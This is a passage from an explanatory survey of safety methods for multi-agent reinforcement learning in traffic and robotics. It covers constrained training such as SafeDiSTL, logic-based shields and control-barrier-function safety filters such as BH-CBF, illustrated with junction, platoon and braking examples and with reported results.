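Some shared limits are easier to handle. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) deals with agents that share a resource budget but whose actions don't affect each other's states. This would apply to drones that fly in separate areas and share an energy budget, but not to cars at a junction. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) addresses the need for global information. In its method, each agent's policy depends only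 on nearby agents, and the multipliers pass through a separate communication network whose links change over time.

Giving every agent the full shared penalty is simple, but it can discourage agents that are already acting correctly. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the example of three warehouse robots pushing one large load towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that were pushing correctly also learn to change course, and the load gets stuck.

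### How SafeDiSTL assigns blame

SafeDiSTL is a training method built on MAPPO. Its first ingredient is a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements that extend over time. (Designers also use temporal logic to build shields.) For the load, the rule is "always keep at least 2 centimetres from every obstacle". Let $g(s_t)$ be the margin at time $t$, the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 2 centimetres. The robustness of a run is its smallest margin,

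$$\rho=\min_t g(s_t),$$

and the cost of the run is −ρ if ρ is negative and zero otherwise. If the margins at five successive moments are 3, 1, −1, −0.5 and −1.5 centimetres, the robustness is −1.5 and the run costs 1.5.

Next, the algorithm spreads that cost over time by assigning each moment only the amount by which its violation exceeds the worst one so far. The five moments receive increments of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, which again add up to 1.5. As a side effect, a violation no worse than an earlier one adds no cost.

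The third step divides each increment among the agents. Because the simulator's equations are differentiable, the algorithm can calculate how strongly a small change in agent $i$'s action at time $t$ would alter the robustness of the whole run, with the other recorded actions held fixed:

$$z_{i,t}=\left\lVert\frac{\partial(-\tilde\rho)}{\partial a_{i,t}}\right\rVert,\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$

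The algorithm uses the smoothed robustness $\tilde\rho$ instead of ρ because the exact minimum depends on a single moment, which would leave many actions with a derivative of zero. If the increment is 1 and the three robots have sensitivities of 6, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The algorithm multiplies these by the number of agents, so the robots are assigned 2.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and the average is still 1.

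From here the method resembles MAPPO-Lagrangian. Critics use each agent's share of the cost to estimate cost advantages, which carry the signal back to earlier decisions, and the policy update subtracts the cost advantage times a multiplier, λ. Because λ depends on the team's total cost over complete runs, the way that cost is divided among agents cannot make the team look safer than it was. Unlike MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier, λ also carries over from one round to the next.

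The weights measure the size of a robot's influence but not its direction. A robot that pushes the load away from the obstacle receives the same share of the cost as one that pushes it equally hard toward the obstacle. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the weights depend on the simulator's model and the amount of smoothing.

### Results with loads and moving teams

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with plain MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO on three simulated tasks. They trained each method six times, using the same number of simulation steps. In the first task, three agents push a heavy package past one, two or three obstacles to a goal. An attempt is a safe success if the package reaches the goal without ever breaking the clearance rule.

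With one obstacle, 35.6% of SafeDiSTL's runs were safe successes, compared with 8.8% for MAPPO, 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and none for MACPO. MAPPO reached the goal more often than SafeDiSTL (75.7% of runs against 42.2%), but in most of those runs it came too close to the obstacle. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's safe successes fell to 3.5% of runs, and it met the clearance rule less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian (17.4% against 21.2%).

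MACPO, the algorithm derived from the strongest theorem, never delivered the package. That result comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and the algorithms also differ in ways unrelated to blame. For example, SafeDiSTL's agents share one network, while MACPO's and MAPPO-Lagrangian's agents have separate ones. A fairer test of how blame is divided is a variant of SafeDiSTL that differs only in blaming all agents equally. With one obstacle, this variant kept its distance in 74.4% of runs, close to the full method's 82.0%, but only 0.2% of runs were safe successes. A different update rule for the multiplier raised that to 5.6%. Under equal blame, the agents learned to avoid the obstacle but also to give up on the delivery, much as in the warehouse example.

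In the navigation task, four agents pass through two barriers while staying within radio range of one another. SafeDiSTL completed the task safely in 43.9% of runs, against 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, 4.4% for MACPO and 0.8% for MAPPO. The improvement came from reaching the goal more often. SafeDiSTL kept to the radio limit throughout in only 54.7% of runs, slightly fewer than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 56.6%. Runs counted as safe could include collisions with obstacles, which were not treated as violations.

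A variant with equal blame that penalized every violation in full, instead of only new maxima, kept the team connected in 90.4% of runs, but the team reached the goal in only 12.6%. An operator might still prefer that variant if losing contact were dangerous.

### The traffic result

The third task comes closest to transport. Six outlying regions send vehicles to one another through a shared centre, the core, and an agent in each region decides how much traffic to admit. The simulator calculates each region's flow from the number of vehicles inside, without modelling individual cars. As that number grows, flow rises to a peak and then falls as congestion builds up.

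The "core cost" therefore measures congestion, not collisions. Its limit is about 8,786 vehicles, the point at which flow has dropped to one vehicle per second. On the curve Zheng and colleagues use, flow peaks at roughly 6.3 vehicles per second with about 3,400 vehicles in the core, so the limit allows heavy congestion and rules out only near-gridlock. The results below are percentages of MAPPO's values.

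| Method | Completed trips | Vehicle-hours in the network | Vehicle-hours in the core | Worst excess over the limit | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MACPO | 47.6 | 105.3 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5 | 105.8 | 10.4 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4 | 102.9 | 8.8 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| SafeDiSTL with equal blame | 78.6 | 102.1 | 7.9 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
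| Equal blame, Adam update for the multiplier | 100.2 | 100.0 | 101.1 | 100.2 | 100.0 |

All the constrained methods except the one in the last row nearly eliminated overloads, and MACPO eliminated them completely. Vehicles spent far less time in the core but slightly more in the network as a whole, because they waited outside the core. Vehicles completed 50% more trips with SafeDiSTL than with MACPO, and 68% more than with MAPPO-Lagrangian.

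The method's division of blame doesn't explain that lead, because it completed even more trips when all agents were blamed equally. The differences in overload were small compared with the spread between training runs. One possible reason is that all six agents add vehicles to the same count, so telling them apart helps less than when robots push a load from different sides. Penalizing only new maxima seems to matter more. When Zheng and colleagues kept equal blame but penalized every violation in full, completed trips fell to 38.8%, with a wide spread between training runs.

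The last row shows how fragile such training can be. Zheng and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each update step, for the multiplier, and the core was overloaded as much as if there had been no limit. The constrained problem was the same in both rows, so writing a limit into the problem does not ensure that training will enforce it.

### What a budget permits in a single run

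The constraint limits only an average, even when the constrained problem is solved perfectly. The merging policy with one crash per 1,000 gaps meets its budget exactly, yet a fleet using it would have about 1,000 crashes a day if it encountered a million such gaps. SafeDiSTL also limits an average, that of the worst violation in each run. If the budget were 1 millimetre, 99 runs with no violation and one with a violation of 10 centimetres would satisfy it.

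Constrained training also doesn't check the limit once training is over, because the vehicle carries only the policy, without the multiplier or the critics. If the policy outputs an action that would take the vehicle into an occupied junction, nothing from constrained training checks that action. Like Gigaflow's incident rate, the measured average applies only to the simulator's traffic.

Defenders of constrained training answer that the stricter methods need knowledge that is often missing. Gu and colleagues object that barrier functions and shields based on prediction need either labelled examples to learn from or particular assumptions about the states and dynamics. Kushwaha and colleagues note that shields rely on a model of the dynamics, a safe set defined in advance or an outside supervisor. A Lagrangian method needs only runs in which it can measure the cost. Those runs usually come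 from a simulator, which is itself a model, but the designer doesn't have to write down its equations or prove anything about them. SafeDiSTL loses part of this advantage because it needs derivatives of the dynamics. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating these derivatives from extra simulations when the equations are unavailable.

This argument is strongest where traffic can recover from a violation, such as a queue that temporarily blocks a junction. For collisions, Kushwaha and colleagues see promise in using a shield to protect the agents early in training, then gradually removing it as their policies become safer. But if the designer removes the shield completely, the finished policy again has only a limit on its average cost.

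## Can a shield block unsafe combinations of actions?

A shield remains active after training. At every step, it checks the agents' actions against a formal rule and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. The designer has to supply the rule and a model of how the environment can change.

### How designers build a shield

Designers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. For the junction with room for one car, the rule is

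$$\square\,\neg\,(\text{A in junction}\ \wedge\ \text{B in junction}),$$

where the square means "always". The rule applies to every step, so it expresses the strictest of the three safety claims.

The second thing a shield needs is an abstract model, a finite list of situations and of what can follow each joint action. The model needs only the details relevant to the rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two agents in a corridor of six cells, where the model records only the distance between them. The agents still have to learn the rest, such as where the rewards are.

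A program then treats the rule and the model as a game. The environment may do anything the model allows, and the agents win if they never break the rule. The program starts with $W_0$, the set of all states that satisfy the rule, and repeatedly removes the states from which the agents cannot be sure of staying in the set:

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some joint action } \mathbf a \text{ has all its possible next states in } W_k\}.$$

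The number of states is finite, so the removals eventually stop. The remaining states are the winning states, and the shield permits a joint action only if every state that could follow it is winning. Designers can compute these permissions in advance and store them in a table, so the shield only has to look them up at run time.

Suppose B has stopped in the junction and A is approaching. In each step, A raises its speed by one cell per step, holds it or lowers it by one, and then moves at the new speed. Its top speed is two. If A is in the cell just before the junction with a speed of two, even braking carries it one cell forward, into B. The program therefore removes this state, although no collision has happened yet. If A has a speed of one, with two free cells between it and the junction, accelerating would take it to the removed state. The shield therefore blocks "accelerate" and leaves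 "hold" and "brake".

If the agents start in a winning state, every permitted action leads to another winning state, so the rule holds at every step, including during training, whatever the neural networks output. The proof assumes that the model includes everything that can happen, that the shield receives the correct state and that the vehicles carry out the permitted actions.

### Masking and replacement

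*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) explains that a shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. Acting before the choice is called action masking, and it removes forbidden actions from the list. If A's policy gives accelerating, holding and braking probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shield forbids accelerating, the probabilities of holding and braking become 0.75 and 0.25.

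The second option is replacement, in which the policy chooses freely and the shield substitutes a safe action for an unsafe choice. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require their shield to change as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action the shield changes also receives a small penalty, which teaches the policy to avoid unsafe choices.

With one agent, a mask and a replacement shield block the same actions. With several agents, a replacement shield that receives all the proposed actions can check the combination, whereas a mask on board each car has to rule out actions before the other cars' actions are known.

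### One car must lose the right to go

At the junction, each car can go or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe: both wait, only A goes, or only B goes. A central shield can permit exactly these three. If each car instead chooses independently from its own list of permitted actions, $L_A$ or $L_B$, the lists permit every combination in $L_A\times L_B$. Permitting both "only A goes" and "only B goes" requires "go" on both lists, which also permits both cars to go at once. No pair of lists therefore permits exactly the three safe joint actions. A safe pair of lists can permit at most two of them, and at least one car is then never allowed to go.

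Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) open *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a case of the same structure. They point out that a simpler method, in which each list contains only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does, performs even worse. Both cars can then only wait, so they never collide but also never cross.

The loss grows with the number of cars. Ten cars at the junction have 1,024 joint actions, of which 11 are safe, the one where no car goes and the ten where exactly one does. Independent lists can keep at most two of those 11.

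The lists may change from moment to moment, so B can be allowed to go once A has cleared the junction. But both cars must then work out matching lists from what they observe.

A central shield avoids this loss, but it has the same drawbacks as a single central policy. Its table grows exponentially with the number of cars, and every car must radio its state and proposed action to the shield at every step.

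### A shield for each part of the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a central shield on four grid maps with two agents each, using a learning algorithm called CQ-learning. After 1,000 training episodes without a shield, the agents still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in the evaluation, depending on the map. With the shield, they had none, and on three of the four maps they also reached their targets in fewer steps. Raising the collision penalty was a poor substitute for the shield, because with a simpler learning algorithm and high penalties, agents on two maps stopped pursuing their targets. However, the researchers could not construct a central shield for more than two agents on these maps.

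Their factored shielding divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield, much as a city might have one for each junction. A shield covers only the agents currently in its block, up to a fixed maximum. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next. If either shield rejects the request, the agent takes a default safe action, such as staying where it is.

This allowed tests with four agents, which moved as particles between positions 0.1 units apart. Over 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields had about 207 collisions in the first task and 14,419 in the second, while shielded agents had none. In the second task, the agents without shields earned more reward than the shielded ones.

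The proof depends on the default action, and grid agents can stop instantly. A car travelling at 14 metres per second keeps moving while it brakes, so its shield would need a model of braking and blocks long enough for the car to stop in. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also had to choose the blocks by hand.

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) observe that agents can also get stuck at the borders between shields, because the shields on either side share no information and reject moves that would have been safe. Their dynamic shields merge when agents come close and split when they move apart. If all the agents gather in one place, the shields merge into a central shield, which brings back the same computing problem. Xiao and colleagues also learn the model from experience instead of assuming it, so they claim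 safety only with high probability.

### Splitting a central shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) split a finished central shield into one shield per agent. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the procedure starts from one joint action known to be safe, then adds actions to each agent's list of allowed actions as long as every combination stays safe and each agent can still tell which state the shield is in.

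At the junction, the procedure might start with both cars waiting. Adding "go" to A's list allows A to go while B waits, which is safe. Adding "go" to B's list as well would allow both to go at once, so the procedure rejects that addition. If it had checked B first, B would have been allowed to go instead.

The guarantee is as strong as the central shield's, and the agents don't need to communicate. Melcer and colleagues report that agents with these local shields performed about as well as agents with a central one in several tasks. Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including a task in which the agents have momentum, while agents trained without a shield had thousands. The momentum task is closer to real driving because vehicles cannot stop instantly.

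The method removes the need for radio, but it still requires an exponential computation to build the central shield first. It also needs a model and a rule. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis later train shields for tasks where neither is available. The elimination argument can't prove these shields safe, because it depends on having both.

### Promises in a fixed order

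*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids the central shield. Its main test is a platoon of ten cars in one lane. The front car accelerates and brakes at random. Each of the nine followers observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

A shield that considers only the car ahead is impossible for most of the followers, because a car in the middle cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. In the model, a crash stops both cars, and a stopped car can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

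The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique for proving large systems correct piece by piece. Number the cars from the back, and let $\phi_i$ be the promise that car $i$ keeps a safe distance to the car ahead. Car 1 has nobody behind it and must keep its promise without any help. Each later car may rely on the promises that come before its own:

$$\text{assuming } \phi_1,\dots,\phi_{i-1},\ \text{the shield of car } i \text{ guarantees } \phi_i.$$

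No promise depends on a later one, so the argument is not circular, and together the promises make the whole platoon safe. The cars need no radio at run time. Someone has to choose suitable promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art, but both of their case studies had a natural choice.

Computing a local shield for each agent takes much less time than computing one central shield. With only two followers, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, when the calculation was less than 3% complete. After they made the problem smaller by reducing the maximum distance from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the local shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine followers could use copies of it. In the second case study, a network of ten chemical production units, the local shields took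 less than a second.

Brorholt and colleagues also trained policies to follow closely by minimizing the sum of all distances over 100 seconds. The shielded cars reached a total of 26,435 with no violations in the evaluation, while the best of ten MAPPO policies without a shield reached 16,854. These totals correspond to average gaps of about 29 and 19 metres. The MAPPO cars followed so closely that they risked crashing, and a significant share of their episodes contained violations even after long training with a penalty for unsafe states.

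The platoon is the closest of these tests to real driving, but its model assumes that every car, including the front one, brakes at no more than 2 metres per second squared. In an emergency, a real car might brake at 8 and stop from 20 metres per second within 25 metres, while a follower limited to 2 would need 100 metres. The proof does not cover that case. The cars also choose among only three accelerations, whereas safety filters for continuous control can correct any value.

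Cars at a junction have no natural order, unlike those in a platoon, so the designer has to choose one. If A comes first, it can't rely on any promise from B and has to promise to wait. B can then rely on that promise and go. The method is safe, but again only one car has the right to go, and the chosen order determines which.

### When the cars observe different things

Until recently, multi-agent shields also required all agents to observe the same information (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*). If a lorry hides B from A's sensors, the two cars may look up different entries in their tables, and both may find "go".

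Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each local shield a memory, which lists all the situations that fit what its agent has observed so far. The shield permits only actions that would be safe in every one of them. If A's observations fit both a situation in which it has the right to go and one in which B has it, A may only wait. Sometimes no action meets this condition, and the shield then reports that it cannot permit any.

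Memory can even make up for a lack of observations. In one example, two agents observe nothing and still reach their targets without colliding, because their shields prescribe a fixed sequence of moves.

The tests use two or three agents on grids of up to five by five cells. On a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, two agents moving at random without a shield collided in 72.7% of runs. The table gives the results for agents moving at random with the less restrictive of two shields. None of these runs had a collision.

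| Agents | How far each agent sees | All reached their targets | Shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | nothing | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

The more cautious shield never failed, but mostly because it made the agents stand still. With this shield, two agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. A run may end with no permitted action even if there is no collision, which is harmless on a grid but dangerous in moving traffic. A shielded car would need a fallback manoeuvre for such cases that is proven safe.

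### Contracts that agents can choose between

Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on one another in both directions. A contract contains one promise per agent, written in temporal logic. At the junction, B might promise to wait until A has cleared, which makes it safe for A to go. A program checks that the promises together imply the original rule and that the agents can keep them using independent lists of actions. For the second check, the program uses the same elimination as before, but a state survives only if it has lists $R_1,\dots,R_n$ for which every combination in $R_1\times\dots\times R_n$ leads to another surviving state. The circular reasoning is sound because the program checks all the promises together before it counts any of them as kept.

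The designer prepares a library of contracts that pass, and training then searches for the one that brings the most reward. Agents switch contracts only between episodes, and Adalat and colleagues prove that every episode stays safe. They also prove that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy, the search over the library includes a solution just as good, but they don't prove that training will find it.

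Under any one contract, still only one car can have "go" on its list at a given moment. But the agents can learn which car should have it, instead of leaving this to the order in which a program or a designer considered the cars.

The guarantee assumes that the model is exact and finite, and that each agent can work out its own list from what it observes. It also requires every agent to use the shield for the agreed contract, so it does not cover a human driver who has not agreed to the contract.

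Two of the six test environments resemble transport. In one, two trains meet on a single track in a seven-by-three grid, and the rule forbids deadlock. The other is a small version of the platoon, with two controlled followers. The rest are a warehouse and three grid puzzles. In three of the six, including the warehouse, no usable ordinary decentralised shield exists for the chosen rule. In the other three, teams using contracts earned more reward than teams using ordinary decentralised shields, and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a central shield.

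Only 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts passed the check for the platoon, and 337 of 4,097 for the trains. Using the library added little to the training time, but that comparison excludes the time needed to build it. Size also remains a problem, because the check covers the states of all agents together. Brorholt and colleagues could handle nine followers because they examine one car at a time.

### Supervisors with hand-written rules

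Designers can also write the checks by hand instead of using the game. For a lane change, a supervisor might replace "change lane" with "stay in lane" unless the next car behind in the target lane is at least 20 metres away. For merging, it might rank the cars, starting with the one nearest the end of the slip road, and predict their paths over the next few seconds. It would then replace any action that brings a car too close to a higher-ranked one. Brorholt and colleagues describe a method of this type in which nearby agents exchange their planned paths and resolve conflicts in an agreed order of priority. Their method requires communication without delay and vehicles that move exactly as predicted.

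If the measurements are right, such a supervisor ensures that no executed action breaks its written rule at the moment of the check. It does not guarantee that no collision will follow. Suppose A changes lanes at 20 metres per second, with B exactly 20 metres behind at 30 metres per second. If B takes one second to react, the gap shrinks to 10 metres. If B then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it closes the remaining 10 metres just as its speed matches A's. If it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits A, even though the lane change satisfied the rule.

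Predicting more steps helps, but a supervisor can still allow an action that makes a collision unavoidable after the last predicted step. In the example with the cells, a supervisor that predicts one step would let A accelerate because the next state contains no collision, but one step later, no action can prevent one. Brorholt and colleagues make the same objection to the dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues, which look a fixed number of steps ahead. The elimination that produces a full shield removes such dead ends. A supervisor lacks this protection unless its designer proves that a safe action will always remain.

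Hand-written rules are still practical because an engineer can read them, change a threshold quickly and apply them to traffic far too large for a safety game. One example is the masking rule for the speed-limit signs controlled by a learned policy on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. Simple rules are safer for signs than for cars because a limit such as "change by at most 10 miles per hour at a time" applies only to the numbers displayed, so a program can check it completely without predicting how drivers will react.

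## Can a safety filter guarantee that vehicles do not collide?

Shields work with a finite list of actions, but a real car's braking, acceleration and steering vary continuously. A safety filter works directly with continuous values. It changes the policy's proposed acceleration and steering as little as necessary to keep the vehicle safe. Many safety filters use a control barrier function (CBF).

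### How a barrier function limits the controls

A barrier function $h$ gives every state $x$ a number, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If car A is driving towards a stationary car B, $h$ could be the gap between them in metres. The filter lets A come closer but limits how much of the gap may disappear in one step:

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1.$$

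With λ = 0.2, the gap may shrink by at most a fifth of its current length in each step, so it can't fall below zero. A gap of 20 metres may shrink to 16 metres in the next step, then to 12.8 and then to 10.24.

Garg and colleagues give the version for continuous time,

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}F(x,u)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0,$$

where $F(x,u)$ is the rate at which the state changes under the control $u$, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When $h$ reaches zero, the control may not reduce it any further.

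At every step, the filter looks for the control closest to the policy's proposal that meets this condition:

$$\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition.}$$

The set $U$ contains the controls that the vehicle can physically carry out. If the control enters the equations of motion linearly, the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do very quickly. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared but the condition requires braking at 1 or more, the filter brakes at exactly 1. If the policy proposes braking at 3, the filter changes nothing.

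The argument that $h$ stays above zero works only if, for every safe state, some control in $U$ meets the condition. Otherwise $h$ is only a candidate barrier function. The filter needs recursive feasibility, which means if it finds a safe control now, it will also find one at every later step.

### Why one step of foresight is not enough

Suppose A approaches the stationary car B at 10 metres per second and can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared. It needs

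$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{10^2}{2\times 6}\approx 8.3\ \text{metres}$$

to stop. The filter updates the controls ten times a second and uses λ = 0.2. A covers 1 metre per step, which is less than a fifth of the gap as long as the gap is above 5 metres. Until then, the filter changes nothing.

The condition is met at every step until the gap is 4 metres, one step after it reaches 5. The condition then allows the gap to shrink by only 0.8 metres in the next step, so A would have to slow from 10 to 8 metres per second within a tenth of a second, a deceleration of 20 metres per second squared. A cannot brake that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution. Even with full braking from that point, A hits B at about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres per hour.

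With a smaller λ of 0.05, the filter starts to act at 20 metres and never requires braking at more than 5 metres per second squared, so A stops in time. At 50 kilometres per hour, however, the same λ requires about 7, which is again too much. This λ also makes A very slow in dense traffic, because A may not drive faster than 1 metre per second when the car ahead is 2 metres away.

On a straight lane, a designer can use the gap minus the stopping distance as the barrier function, $h=\text{gap}-v^2/(2b)$. But in a roundabout, cars approach one another at changing angles while they brake and steer. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) point out in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that no general method yields a valid barrier function for vehicles with limited controls.

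This weakness affects earlier work on MARL for connected cars. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach For Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) claims a provable safety guarantee for both training and execution. Han, Zhou and colleagues use barrier functions to test discrete actions such as lane changes, and they report that their cars always kept a safe distance in the CARLA simulator. *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (2022) describes a related shield that solves a quadratic program for each candidate action. For a lane change, the program includes the nearest vehicles ahead and in the neighbouring lanes.

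Xu and colleagues object that Han and colleagues' guarantee assumes the quadratic program has a solution at every step. When there is no solution, the car makes an emergency stop, but there is no proof that it can stop in time.

### Learning the barrier from simulation

One response is to train a neural network to recognise states from which a collision is no longer avoidable. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) does this for large groups of robots and drones. Each agent calculates its barrier value from its own state and those of the neighbours and obstacles within its sensing radius, using a graph neural network that accepts any number of neighbours. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of the sensing radius, so the value doesn't jump when another agent comes within range.

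Zhang and colleagues prove that a single barrier function can prevent collisions in a group of any size. The proof assumes that the agents can satisfy the barrier condition in every state, and that no agents are colliding when all their barrier values are zero or above. Earlier proofs applied only to a fixed number of agents, so they could not guarantee that a barrier trained with 8 agents would be safe with 1,000.

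During training, a simulator runs the current policy and labels the states it encounters. It labels a state unsafe if there is a collision. A state is labelled safe only if the agent avoids collisions for a set number of further steps, 32 in most of the experiments. All other states stay unlabelled. A drone flying too fast to avoid a wall is therefore not labelled safe just because it hasn't hit the wall yet. When Zhang and colleagues looked only 4 steps ahead, more agents collided.

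Training penalises the barrier network wherever its value has the wrong sign or the barrier condition fails. A second network, the policy, learns to imitate the solution of the quadratic program, so the agents don't need a central computer to solve it during operation. Training with 8 agents took about three hours on one graphics processor.

In simulations of 1,024 agents with simple, linear dynamics moving among 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents reached their goals without a collision, so up to 20 collided or failed to arrive. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 55% with more realistic dynamics, including a model of the small Crazyflie drone. They also flew real Crazyflies, including a group of eight that exchanged positions.

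Fewer agents reached their goals as the space became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues suspect that deadlocks are the cause, because the simple controller that steers each agent towards its goal cannot resolve them. InforMARL, a variant of MAPPO trained with a collision penalty, got nearly all agents to their goals but caused more collisions. Hand-written barriers showed the same trade-off as λ in the braking example. With a cautious setting, the agents were about as safe as with GCBF+, but many never reached their goals. With a permissive setting, the filter required stronger controls than the agents could apply, so they were less safe.

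The theorem doesn't apply to the trained network, because nobody has verified that the network meets the barrier condition in every state. Zero training error shows only that the network meets the condition in the states the simulator produced. Garg and colleagues therefore rate learned barriers as safe in theory but not in practice.

### Asking whether every car can still stop

Xu and colleagues calculate the barrier value from a prediction instead of learning it. Their filter for connected cars, the Backup-Horizon CBF (BH-CBF), checks whether, after the proposed action, every car could still brake to a stop without a collision.

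BH-CBF treats each car as a rectangle. Many filters for groups of robots use discs, but a disc around a car 4.6 metres long and 2 metres wide has a diameter of 5 metres, so the discs of two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would overlap. In BH-CBF, the margin $h$ for two cars is the distance between their rectangles minus a required clearance of 10 centimetres. Similar margins keep each car at least 2 centimetres from the boundaries of its route.

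At every step, the filter predicts a fallback manoeuvre in which each car brakes as hard as it can and steers towards the centre of its route. At 10 metres per second, with brakes of 6 metres per second squared and steps of 0.1 seconds, a car stops within 17 steps. The filter adds two steps to allow for the action it is testing, so the prediction covers 1.9 seconds. It then takes the smallest margin along this prediction, the backup value:

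$$B_e(x_k)=\min_{1\le t\le N}h_e\big(\bar\xi_{k+t\mid k}\big).$$

Here $e$ stands for one safety requirement, such as the clearance between A and B, $N$ is the number of predicted steps, and $\bar\xi_{k+t\mid k}$ contains the positions and headings that the filter predicts at step $k$ for $t$ steps later. The barrier condition now applies to this value instead of the present margin:

$$B_e(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,B_e(x_k).$$

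If A is driving at 10 metres per second and is 20 metres from the stationary car B, it can brake to a stop with roughly 11 metres to spare. With λ = 0.5, its next action may reduce this margin, but not below 5.5 metres. The permitted loss shrinks as A gets closer, so A has to slow down while its brakes can still stop it in time.

Full braking meets the condition whenever the cars can still stop safely. After one step of braking, the new prediction is the rest of the old one, so its smallest margin can't be lower. Any other permitted action also leaves every car able to stop safely, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. BH-CBF therefore has the recursive feasibility that the one-step condition lacks. The requirements also can't conflict, because full braking satisfies all of them at once.

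### Dividing the margin between two cars

The margin between cars A and B depends on both cars' controls, but each car calculates only its own, without information about the other's next action. Some earlier filters allow each car to cause half of the permitted loss of margin, which is correct in continuous time. Over a tenth of a second, however, the two cars' movements interact, partly because the direction of the shortest gap between them changes as they move. Two control changes that are acceptable separately can then together reduce the margin by more than the permitted amount.

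BH-CBF fixes the direction in advance. Both cars broadcast their states and routes, so both can calculate the same two braking predictions. For each predicted moment $t$, they measure the gap $\bar d_t$ between the predicted rectangles and the direction in which it lies. Along that direction, the two cars together may use up a budget of

$$\eta_t=\bar d_t-0.1-(1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)\ \text{metres}.$$

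Suppose the smallest predicted gap is 2.1 metres, so that the backup value is 2 metres, and λ is 0.5. At the moment of the smallest gap, the budget is 2.1 − 0.1 − (0.5 × 2) = 1 metre. At a moment when the predicted gap is 4.1 metres, the budget is 4.1 − 0.1 − (0.5 × 2) = 3 metres.

The two cars split the whole budget, and the car approaching the other gets the larger share. If A follows B and their centres are 10 metres apart, A gets about 76%, because B is moving away and needs very little. A may then take any action that brings it closer to B than its own braking prediction, as long as the difference is no more than its share. The same rule applies to B, so the remaining gap is always large enough if both cars stay within their shares.

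Because the cars do not exchange their intended controls, the filter rejects some safe combinations, for example when A uses more than its share and B uses less. Separate lists of permitted actions at the junction also exclude some safe combinations.

### The exact check and the fallback

The exact conditions are too complicated for a quadratic program, so the filter solves one with linear approximations and checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails, the filter adds the violated conditions and tries again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, the car performs the fallback manoeuvre for that step. Unlike the emergency stop in Han and colleagues' shield, this manoeuvre comes with a proof that the car can stop safely.

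A state is certified if all the present margins and all the backup values are at least zero. Xu and colleagues prove that if the cars start in a certified state and all run the filter, they remain in certified states. Every car then has a permitted control at every step, and no car hits another car or a lane boundary at any control step. This holds whatever the neural networks output, even on maps that are new to the policy.

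The proof makes three assumptions:

- The cars move exactly as the kinematic bicycle model, a standard description of steering and speed, predicts.
- The cars start in a state from which they can avoid a collision, and any car that joins them later preserves this property.
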